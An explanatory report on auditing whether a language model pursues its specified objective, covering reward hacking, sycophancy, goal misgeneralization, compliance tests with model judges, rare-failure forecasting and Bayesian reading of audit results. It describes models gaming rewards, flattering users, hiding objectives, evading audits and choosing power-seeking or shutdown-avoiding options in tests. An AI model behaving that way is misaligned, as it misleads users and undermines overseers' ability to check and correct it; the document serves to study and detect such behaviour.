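# Auditing whether a trained language model pursues its specified objective

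## Specifications, learned objectives and audits

An alignment audit investigates whether a trained AI model pursues the objective that its developer specified. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text (the prompt) and produce more text (the response). Developers specify what a model should do partly in prose, such as the Model Spec published by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and partly through rules that assign numerical scores to responses during training. Both are specifications. Neither is stored in the trained model in a form that an auditor could read, so the auditor has to infer what the model is aiming at. The learned objective is the aim that best explains and predicts the trained model's behaviour. This definition leaves open whether anything inside the model resembles a goal, which researchers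 dispute.

### From text prediction to reward

A language model is a network of simple processing units, and its output depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The weights are learned in training rather than set by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, and that the model comes to rely on whatever patterns this process discovers.

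Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's next two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, follow the Model Spec and appeal to users. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

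A policy, written π(y | x), is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. A reward function r(x, y) gives each response to a prompt a score. In chess or Go, the score is easy to define because the rules determine the result. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that text generation has no such external rule for scoring. Developers therefore have to construct the reward from data. The usual method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its score serves as the reward.

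Suppose a developer wants a helpful assistant and rewards a model for answers that raters like. Training could produce a model that aims to help or one that aims to win approval. On most prompts, nobody could tell which it was. Either model would correctly say how many grams are in an ounce, because raters approve of correct figures. The two aims lead to different answers only when the helpful answer is unwelcome, as when a user is proud of a flawed business plan, or when the rater cannot see what is wrong with a bad answer, as when a program contains a bug that takes an hour to find.

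### How the learned objective can depart from the specification

Part of the gap between what a developer wants and what a model pursues arises before the model has learned anything. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that are often conflated as "reward": what the developer wants, such as a correct answer; the ratings that people give, often in a hurry; and the automated imitation of those ratings used in training. For the assistant, these are helpfulness, raters' approval and the reward model's score, and training directly optimizes only the score. This distinction is useful even if the paper's experimental results don't hold up. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators while barely improving correctness. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans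 via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and highly prone to exploitation. In the one experiment they corrected, they found no evidence for the original claims.

Better evidence that approval and helpfulness pay differently comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. In the idealised case that they analyse, reinforcement learning turns the baseline model's policy π₀ into

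π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where β sets how hard training pushes. Each response becomes more or less common according to its score, and the reason for the score appears nowhere in the formula. If agreeable responses score well on prompts that contain a mistake, training makes agreement more common on those prompts.

To find out how often that condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The team then drew several responses from a model and kept only the highest-scoring one. Drawing more responses increased sycophancy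 on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest. Because the researchers instructed the model to agree or to correct, the 30 to 40 per cent measures how often the reward favours agreement and is little evidence of how often a deployed chatbot flatters.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, so its written specification and the rewards it used in training conflicted on this point.

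Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward used in training without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats it as closely related to specification gaming, a broader term for satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its intended outcome. A model might flatter a rater, write a program that passes the visible tests and fails on everything else, or tamper with the scoring software. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds a less obvious form, the neglect of any quality that nobody measures. It also cites results from a benchmark of tasks with software tools, where DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. This suggests that further reinforcement learning may increase reward hacking, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

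Reward hacking describes behaviour, and several objectives could produce it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets out the main candidates. In the assistant's case, the model might value approval for its own sake. It might have an unrelated long-term aim, and seek approval because a high score would get it deployed, where it could pursue that aim. Or it might have no unified aim, only habits (agreeing, praising, sounding sure) that training happened to reinforce. All three earn the same reward during training but lead to quite different behaviour once the model has new options, which is why the post objects to treating the behaviour and the motive as the same thing.

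A model can learn the wrong objective even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot and incurred repeated penalties, while still steering competently around obstacles. The reward had been correct throughout, but following the partner had worked just as well in training as pursuing the right order. The same team gave a language model ten worked examples of algebra dialogues, each with two unknown quantities to ask the user about. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked what 6 was. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the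 underlying condition precisely. Training is ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation that training covers. If the assistant's raters had been infallible and the training prompts had never put approval in conflict with help, the reward could not have favoured one aim over the other.

### Compliance, explanation and prediction

An auditor can ask whether the assistant's responses comply with the specification, what objective explains them, and how the model will act in untested situations. These questions are easy to confuse because good behaviour in tests seems reassuring on all three.

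Checking whether a model's responses comply with a specification requires the specification, a set of prompts and a way to judge each response, but no theory of what objective the model pursues. The check covers only the behavior that the tests measure. Before the GPT-4o release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

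Explanation is harder because compliant behaviour has more than one possible source. A helpful model and an approval-seeking one would both give accurate, courteous answers to ordinary questions, so even a thousand such answers would not distinguish them. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) uses the phrase "right for the wrong reasons" for models whose good conduct has a source their developers would reject. Bad answers are ambiguous too. A model that confirms a user's wrong date may be flattering the user or may not know the date, so Shapira and colleagues exclude errors that a model would make even if the user had expressed no view. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in small grid worlds and found that some apparently safe behaviour reflected a misunderstanding of the task. Shah and colleagues cautiously describe behaviour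 as consistent with a goal in a given setting if one can view it as performing that task well. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, and this consistency does not show whether the model represents any of them internally.

Most people want an audit to help them predict what a model will do. An auditor who knew that approval drives the assistant could predict that it will praise the flawed business plan, but could not predict this from its 99 per cent accuracy on unit conversions. A model's behaviour also depends on what it is able to do and how it interprets its circumstances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

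### Weighing one objective against another

Since evidence rarely proves an objective outright, much of the work on audits uses the language of probability. The prior is the probability that the auditor gives a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E).

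Odds are often simpler to work with when comparing two hypotheses. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

For example, suppose an auditor thinks there is a one in four chance that the assistant seeks approval and otherwise assumes it aims to help, so the odds are 1 to 3. The auditor asks a question while stating a false belief, and the assistant agrees with the belief. If an approval-seeking model would do this 60 per cent of the time and a helpful one, through ordinary error, 10 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds become 6 to 3, and the probability of approval-seeking rises from a quarter to two thirds. A correct unit conversion has a likelihood ratio of about 1 because both models would nearly always supply it, so even thousands of such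 answers would give the auditor little evidence about the objective.

### The working parts of an audit

The calculation contains most of what an audit needs. It starts from hypotheses, which are the objectives being compared. These may be two named candidates, as with the assistant, or an infinite family of reward functions. If the true objective is not among them, the audit can still give a wrong answer with high confidence.

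The evidence can be responses to prompts, comparisons with the baseline model, training data, or measurements of activity inside the network. Its value depends on how the auditor gathered it. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs, what counted as an exploit, whether the model could inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour persisted after the loophole was closed.

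An auditor also needs a behavioural model, the assumption that links objectives to behaviour. Figures like the 60 and 10 per cent above come from this assumption. If the auditor assumes that a model always gives the best response according to its objective, a single sycophantic answer rules out the hypothesis that the assistant aims to help. If the auditor allows for mistakes, the same answer only lowers the hypothesis's probability. Two auditors with identical transcripts can therefore disagree without either miscalculating, because their behavioural models differ.

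The last two parts are a rule for updating, of which Bayes' rule is the standard example, and a verdict. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) combines all of these parts in an audit of a language model trained to produce less toxic text. Its hypotheses are reward functions that add up weighted features of a response, and its prior treats no feature as more important than another. The evidence is pairs of responses to the same prompts, one from the trained model and one from its baseline. In the behavioural model, the trained model's response is more likely to be preferred the more its reward exceeds that of the baseline's response. The verdict is a probability distribution over reward functions, along with checks on how far to trust it. Anthropic's audits are looser. Teams of researchers investigated a model by any means their level of access allowed, and the verdict was a written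 explanation of what caused its odd behaviour.

### Where the idea came from

The formal approach derives from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for behaviour that maximises it. Ng and Russell posed the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach machines skills by example and to discover what reward a natural system is optimising. They also found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which has remained a difficulty since. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir responded with a Bayesian version, which keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one.

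For years, inverse reinforcement learning was applied mainly in robotics and control. Joselowitz and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024 to reconstruct the rewards behind models trained with human feedback. In 2025, Bou and colleagues used a Bayesian version, arguing that a single best estimate hides how many other objectives would fit. Anthropic researchers approached the same question differently in audits published in March 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and then tested whether other teams could find it.

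## Testing outputs against a written specification

The most direct audit counts how often a model's answers break the rules its developer has published. The result depends heavily on how the auditor picks the prompts and who judges the answers. A model that gets a perfect score on a thousand prompts could still fail many times when it answers millions.

### How SpecEval works

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models from six developers against written specifications. It first split three published documents into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a Google chatbot from 2022. The statements range from narrow rules, such as that a refusal should usually be one sentence long, to broad instructions, such as to be "rationally optimistic".

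GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then wrote the test prompts. For each statement, it proposed scenarios in which the rule would matter, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and turned them into specific prompts. It also answered the prompts and rated its own answers from 1 to 5 for compliance, and the ratings guided the next round of scenarios. After three rounds, the team kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and checked a small random subset by hand. The paper's main text describes the selected prompts as spread evenly across the ratings, but its algorithm favours prompts whose answers were rated below 3. Either method gives difficult prompts more weight than they would have in ordinary use, so the scores do not estimate how often users encounter a violation.

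In the last step, a language model judge received each answer with the relevant statement and examples of good and bad answers, and returned a yes-or-no verdict. In the main measure, three-way consistency, the same model answers and judges, using its own developer's specification. Ahmed and colleagues consider this a minimum standard because a company's model should at least satisfy the company's rules as the model itself interprets them.

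By their own judgement, Anthropic's model complied 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent, so even the best of the three failed almost one prompt in five. Averaging the verdicts of three judges, one from each company, gave similar results. The scores are weak evidence about which company's model follows its rules most faithfully, because each model faced a different set of rules. Google's model was tested against the Sparrow rules, which Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* may no longer apply to the company's models.

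Three-way consistency can also overstate compliance. A model that mistakes flattery for warmth when it answers may make the same mistake when it judges, and the audit will then record the answer as compliant. Ahmed and colleagues found that the OpenAI and Google judges slightly favoured their own answers.

### What an automated judge gets wrong

One prompt described a friend lying unconscious beside a swimming pool and asked for CPR instructions while an ambulance was on its way. Models from all three companies gave the instructions, and every judge marked every answer as a violation because the statement on preventing imminent harm asks for a disclaimer and generic advice, and the answers were too detailed. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these verdicts to a badly worded rule and an over-literal reading of it. Anyone who saw only the low scores would conclude that the models neglect people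 in danger, when in fact they gave detailed help.

Human judges are not a reliable standard either. The team asked three people to label 60 answers and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of people scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. On average, the automated judges agreed with each person at least as well as the other people did, but that is easy to achieve when the people agree so little. The researchers attribute the low scores to most of the answers being compliant, which lowers kappa.

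Models used as judges can flag quite different shares of the same responses, depending on which company made them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 per cent.

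If the auditor knows how often a judge errs, some algebra can correct the rate. Let p be the share of answers that the judge passes, q₁ the probability that it passes a compliant answer, and q₀ the probability that it fails a violating one. Applied to compliance, the estimator in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which dates back to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, puts the true compliance rate at

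(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of compliant answers (q₁ = 0.9) and fails 80 per cent of those that break a rule (q₀ = 0.8). If it passes 80 per cent of all answers, the corrected compliance rate is about 86 per cent. Judge errors matter even more when violations are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the judge catches 90 per cent of violations but wrongly flags 2 per cent of good answers. Only about one in 23 flagged answers then breaks the rule.

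The auditor has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled answers, and a judge's error rates on one model's answers may not carry over to another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a mismatch between the labelled answers and the tested ones can cause bias that the paper's own diagnostics would miss. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that taking a majority vote among several judge models helps less than it would if the judges were independent, because the models tend to make the same mistakes.

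Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, wrote test prompts for rules from eleven documents, including the OpenAI and Anthropic specifications, and had judges from three companies score the answers. One model's overall score varied by as much as 22 points out of 100 depending on the judge, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. GPT-4o broke the firmest rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, those worded with "must" or similar, on 35 per cent of prompts according to the main judge and on 22.5 and 42.5 per cent according to the other two. The test used a version of the Model Spec written sixteen months after that GPT-4o model, so some of the violations may be of rules that did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

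OpenAI tries to reduce misreadings by telling the judge what compliance means for each prompt. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a short rubric that researchers checked against example answers labelled by people. GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur. The prompts were simple, everyday requests, whereas for its safety tests of GPT-5.6 OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates on those tests do not represent normal traffic.

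### Counting failures

Even with a perfect judge and a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use, chance affects the score. OpenAI's model scored 75.9 per cent on 920 prompts, for which the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 points either way. But two judges in the same audit could differ by more than 9 points on one model's answers, so using more prompts would have done little to make the score more trustworthy.

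Sampling matters much more when the test finds no failures at all. If the model fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all 1,000 test prompts, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 per cent of such tests would produce at least one failure. Concluding that the failure rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 0.3 per cent would also require a prior.

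In Rhodes and Singer's audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the firmest rules in Anthropic's constitution on 88 prompts, which gives an upper bound of about 3.4 per cent on its violation rate. But those prompts came from about 22 rules, four per rule, and a model that follows a rule on one prompt will probably follow it on the others. If the four prompts for a rule always had the same result, the audit would in effect have only 22 trials, and the bound would rise to about 13 per cent.

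A test of ordinary size is almost uninformative about serious but rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a test of 1,000 prompts would find no failures 99 per cent of the time, yet a system that answers a million prompts a day would fail about ten times daily. An auditor would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 100,000. These calculations assume that test prompts resemble those in use, and the bound can be far too low if they do not.

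### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Recording a single yes or no for each prompt loses information because language models choose their words partly at random. A prompt that produced a refusal in one test might produce a harmful answer once in fifty attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a given prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest one in a much larger deployment.

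The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score s = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Statistical results on extreme values suggest that, among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the fraction scoring above s falls roughly in a straight line as s increases. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n deployment prompts, they find the score that a fraction 1/n of prompts should exceed, by solving

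log(1/n) = a·s + b

for s, where a and b come from the fitted line, and then convert s back into a probability. With 1,000 test prompts, the ten highest scores cover the top 1 per cent, and extending the line to 1/100,000 gives a forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000.

To test the method, the team generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract instructions for making the substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts was to succeed, then compared each forecast with the actual probability. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts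 outside that tenfold range must have been far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked for a telltale keyword. The method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half 75 per cent of the time.

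Another experiment bears more directly on what a model aims at. The team wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no system prompt in the test sample had raised that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model would do when it can act freely.

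The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which is false if attackers adapt to the model. Each forecast uses a line fitted to only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can change its slope, and a small sample may not include values extreme enough for the relationship to be linear. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating a million-fold. The auditor must also know in advance which behaviour to measure.

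### Tests that can stop at any time

The 3/n bound assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance. An auditor may instead want to watch the results come in and stop once the answer is clear. Doing this with an ordinary significance test raises the false-alarm rate, because each look at the data is another chance for a fluke to cross the threshold. Anytime-valid tests keep that rate under control however often the auditor looks.

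One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis, the claim being tested. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and can never go into debt. The odds are set so that, if the null hypothesis is true, no bet makes money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of the gambler's wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent.

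Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model breaks a rule in at most 1 per cent of its answers. One suitable bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 10.9 after each violation and by 0.9 after each compliant answer. At a violation rate of exactly 1 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the true rate is 10 per cent, wealth tends to grow and typically reaches 20 after about 20 answers. The gambler can change the size of the bet, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

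Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, brought this approach to model audits by adapting a more general betting test. Their null hypothesis is that a model behaves like its baseline model to within a tolerance ε. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring program rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier rounds to tell the two sets of scores apart, places the bet. If b is the baseline's score and b′ the current model's, wealth is multiplied by

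(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

If the network can reliably distinguish the two models by more than the tolerance, wealth grows.

The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. With Llama 3, the test detected the versions closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 prompts, and needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent. In a separate experiment on translation quality, the test distinguished Llama 3 from a specialised multilingual model in nearly every run after 100 prompts.

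Richter and colleagues say the test is not designed to catch highly isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. It also detects departures from the baseline rather than from the specification. If the baseline model already flattered its users, the test would not flag an update that left the flattery unchanged.

### Choosing which answers to label

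Human labels cost more than automated verdicts, so it makes sense to collect them where they are most useful. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) combines a betting test with an automated judge to decide whether an update has made a model more accurate, less accurate or neither, to within a tolerance. The judge predicts the outcome for every prompt, people label a few prompts chosen at random with unequal probabilities, and the labels correct the judge's average. Because the three-way decision could wrongly reject either of two true hypotheses, each test has to reach a wealth of 2/α instead of 1/α, or 40 for an error rate of 5 per cent.

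Neyman allocation, which mostly labels prompts where the judge's prediction is uncertain, minimises the variance of the estimate but works badly with betting. Suppose the judge assigns a 99 per cent probability to only the new version answering a question correctly. Neyman allocation will rarely label that question, and it compensates by giving the label a large weight when it does. If the judge is wrong, a large bet could then make the gambler's wealth negative. Since that is not allowed, every bet has to be small, and wealth grows slowly even if the judge is never wrong. Zhou and colleagues' design instead labels each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction.

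In simulations with 3,000 prompts, Neyman allocation needed on average 6.49 times as many labels as the new design. Uniform sampling needed 1.16 times as many with the judge and 2.45 times as many without it. The differences were larger on real updates tested with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Neyman allocation needed 9.47 times as many labels there, and uniform sampling without a judge needed 5.41 times as many. None of the 9,600 runs on these questions ended in a wrong decision.

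The same method could test whether an update has changed a model's compliance, by replacing "answers correctly" with "complies". But it assumes the human label is correct. This assumption is reasonable for a multiple-choice question with an answer key, but much less reasonable for a rule about optimism on which three people agree little better than chance.

### What a compliance rate leaves open

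The assistant in the earlier example might aim either to help its users or to win their approval. Suppose two versions of it both comply on 95 per cent of prompts. One fails on a scattering of unrelated prompts, mostly because it has misunderstood them. The other fails almost only when a user is proud of a bad idea, which is much better evidence of approval-seeking. An auditor who wants to learn about objectives therefore needs the individual failures as well as their total. Chan makes the related point that a difference between 95 and 98 per cent adherence may not mean anything.

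A specification also limits what a compliance test can look for. Chan observes that a developer is unlikely to publish a rule revealing that its model has a secret loyalty, so a model could follow every published rule and still have one. A hidden aim might also affect behaviour only in situations that the prompts leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges, in its discussion of alignment tests, that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. A clean record should reassure an auditor more if a model with the wrong objective would often have failed the same prompts.

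## How test results change belief about the objective

An auditor needs three numbers to work out how much a test result should change the probability that a model's objective differs from the specified one: the prior probability of a difference, the audit's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is the probability that the audit flags a model whose objective differs, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a model whose objective matches.

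### From an audit result to a probability

In this invented example, the auditor starts with a 10 per cent probability that the objective is wrong, which is odds of 1 to 9. The audit flags 80 per cent of models with a wrong objective and 5 per cent of sound ones. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | wrong objective) / P(result | sound objective).

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16, which raises the probability from 10 per cent to 64 per cent (odds of 16 to 9). A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the probability from 10 per cent to about 2.3 per cent.

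If 100 out of 1,000 models had a wrong objective, and an audit flagged 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 sound models, 45 of the 125 flags would be false. A flagged model would therefore have a 36 per cent chance of being sound, even though the audit flags only 5 per cent of sound models.

If the sensitivity is only 20 per cent, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and lowers the probability only from 10 to 8.6 per cent. A flag from the same audit still raises it to 31 per cent. If the sensitivity is 5 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate, neither result changes the probability.

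A high probability after a test can therefore come almost entirely from what was assumed before it. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with made-up numbers for a conventional program. A correct program passes its tests 98.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 33.1 per cent, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. The program is assumed to be 98.5 per cent likely to be correct before testing, and a pass raises that to 99.5 per cent. Incorrect programs pass so often partly because the program and the test oracle come from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make both wrong. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a test has been passed, which in a compliance test is the automated judge.

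### When nobody knows the sensitivity

To measure sensitivity, an auditor needs models known to have a wrong objective. Researchers have trained such models on purpose, but these may be easier or harder to catch than models that go wrong by accident. An auditor who thinks that sensitivities of 80 and 20 per cent are equally likely should use the average, 50 per cent, for a single audit. A clean result then leaves a 5.5 per cent probability that the objective is wrong.

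*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that if an audit is known to detect a fraction p of failures, dividing the number found by p estimates the true number. If p is unknown, the audit gives only an upper limit on how aligned the system is. The paper adds that audits could plausibly get worse at detecting failures as systems grow, because some bad behaviour survives by evading them. Measured alignment could then stay flat while true alignment fell towards zero.

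### Ten tests with the same blind spot

Suppose the auditor runs ten tests, each with the 80 per cent sensitivity and 5 per cent false-alarm rate of the first example, and all ten come back clean. If the results were independent given the objective, the auditor could multiply the odds of a wrong objective by 0.21 ten times, which would reduce its probability to about 1 in 53 million.

But suppose the tests share a blind spot. One in six models with a wrong objective behaves exactly like a sound model on all of them, and each test flags it only 5 per cent of the time. Each test flags the other five in six 95 per cent of the time. The average sensitivity is still 80 per cent:

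(5/6 × 0.95) + (1/6 × 0.05) = 0.80.

Ten clean results practically rule out the models outside the blind spot, since each had only a 0.05¹⁰ chance of passing all ten tests. Models inside it were as likely to pass as sound models. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/6, which moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:54, a probability of 1.8 per cent. The first clean result had already lowered the probability to 2.3 per cent, and the second to 1.84 per cent. The other eight lowered it by less than 0.03 of a percentage point, and a thousand more would leave it at about 1.8 per cent.

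A general formula in Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, shows why. If C is the claim that the objective is sound and E₁ and E₂ are two pieces of evidence,

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

A second piece of evidence adds most when it was unlikely given the first. In the example, a sound model had a 95 per cent chance of passing the second test, and a model known only to have passed the first had a 94.6 per cent chance, so the second pass added little. A different kind of test would add more. If an eleventh test could catch half of the models in the blind spot, with the same false-alarm rate, a pass would lower the probability that the model is unsound from 1.8 to about 1 per cent.

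If each of ten tests has a 5 per cent false alarm rate and the false alarms are independent, about 40 per cent of sound models will fail at least one test. An auditor who treats any single failure as proof will therefore wrongly conclude that many sound models pursue the wrong objective.

### Where a prior could come from

Nobody knows what share of released models has a wrong objective, because finding out would require reliable audits. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have more evidence to start from. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, list successful operation elsewhere, reuse of code already analysed in detail, and the quality of the development process. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how assessors of aircraft software convert confidence in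 the development process into a probability that the software has no faults, then update that probability after failure-free flight tests. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of the aviation standard that governs such work.

A model's training history can suggest which wrong objectives to worry about. If the reward often favoured agreeing with users' errors, as Shapira and colleagues found with public reward models, the auditor should give approval-seeking a higher prior than if the reward had penalised such agreement. That prior already reflects the training data, so the auditor must not count the same data again as new evidence.

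An earlier model's good record is also evidence about a new model, provided that the new one is no worse. Researchers have worked out how to carry over a good record from one version of a vehicle's software to the next, but their method assumes that the change was an improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic would have violated that assumption.

The weakest basis for a prior is theory about which objectives training favours. An auditor cannot rank objectives by reward alone if they earn it equally well. The auditor might argue that one of them is simpler or easier for training to reach, but others can reasonably reject that argument and choose a different prior.

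### How far the prior matters

The table applies the two audits from the first example, both with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, to three priors.

| Prior probability of a wrong objective | After a flag (80% sensitivity) | After a clean result (80% sensitivity) | After a clean result (20% sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% | 46% |

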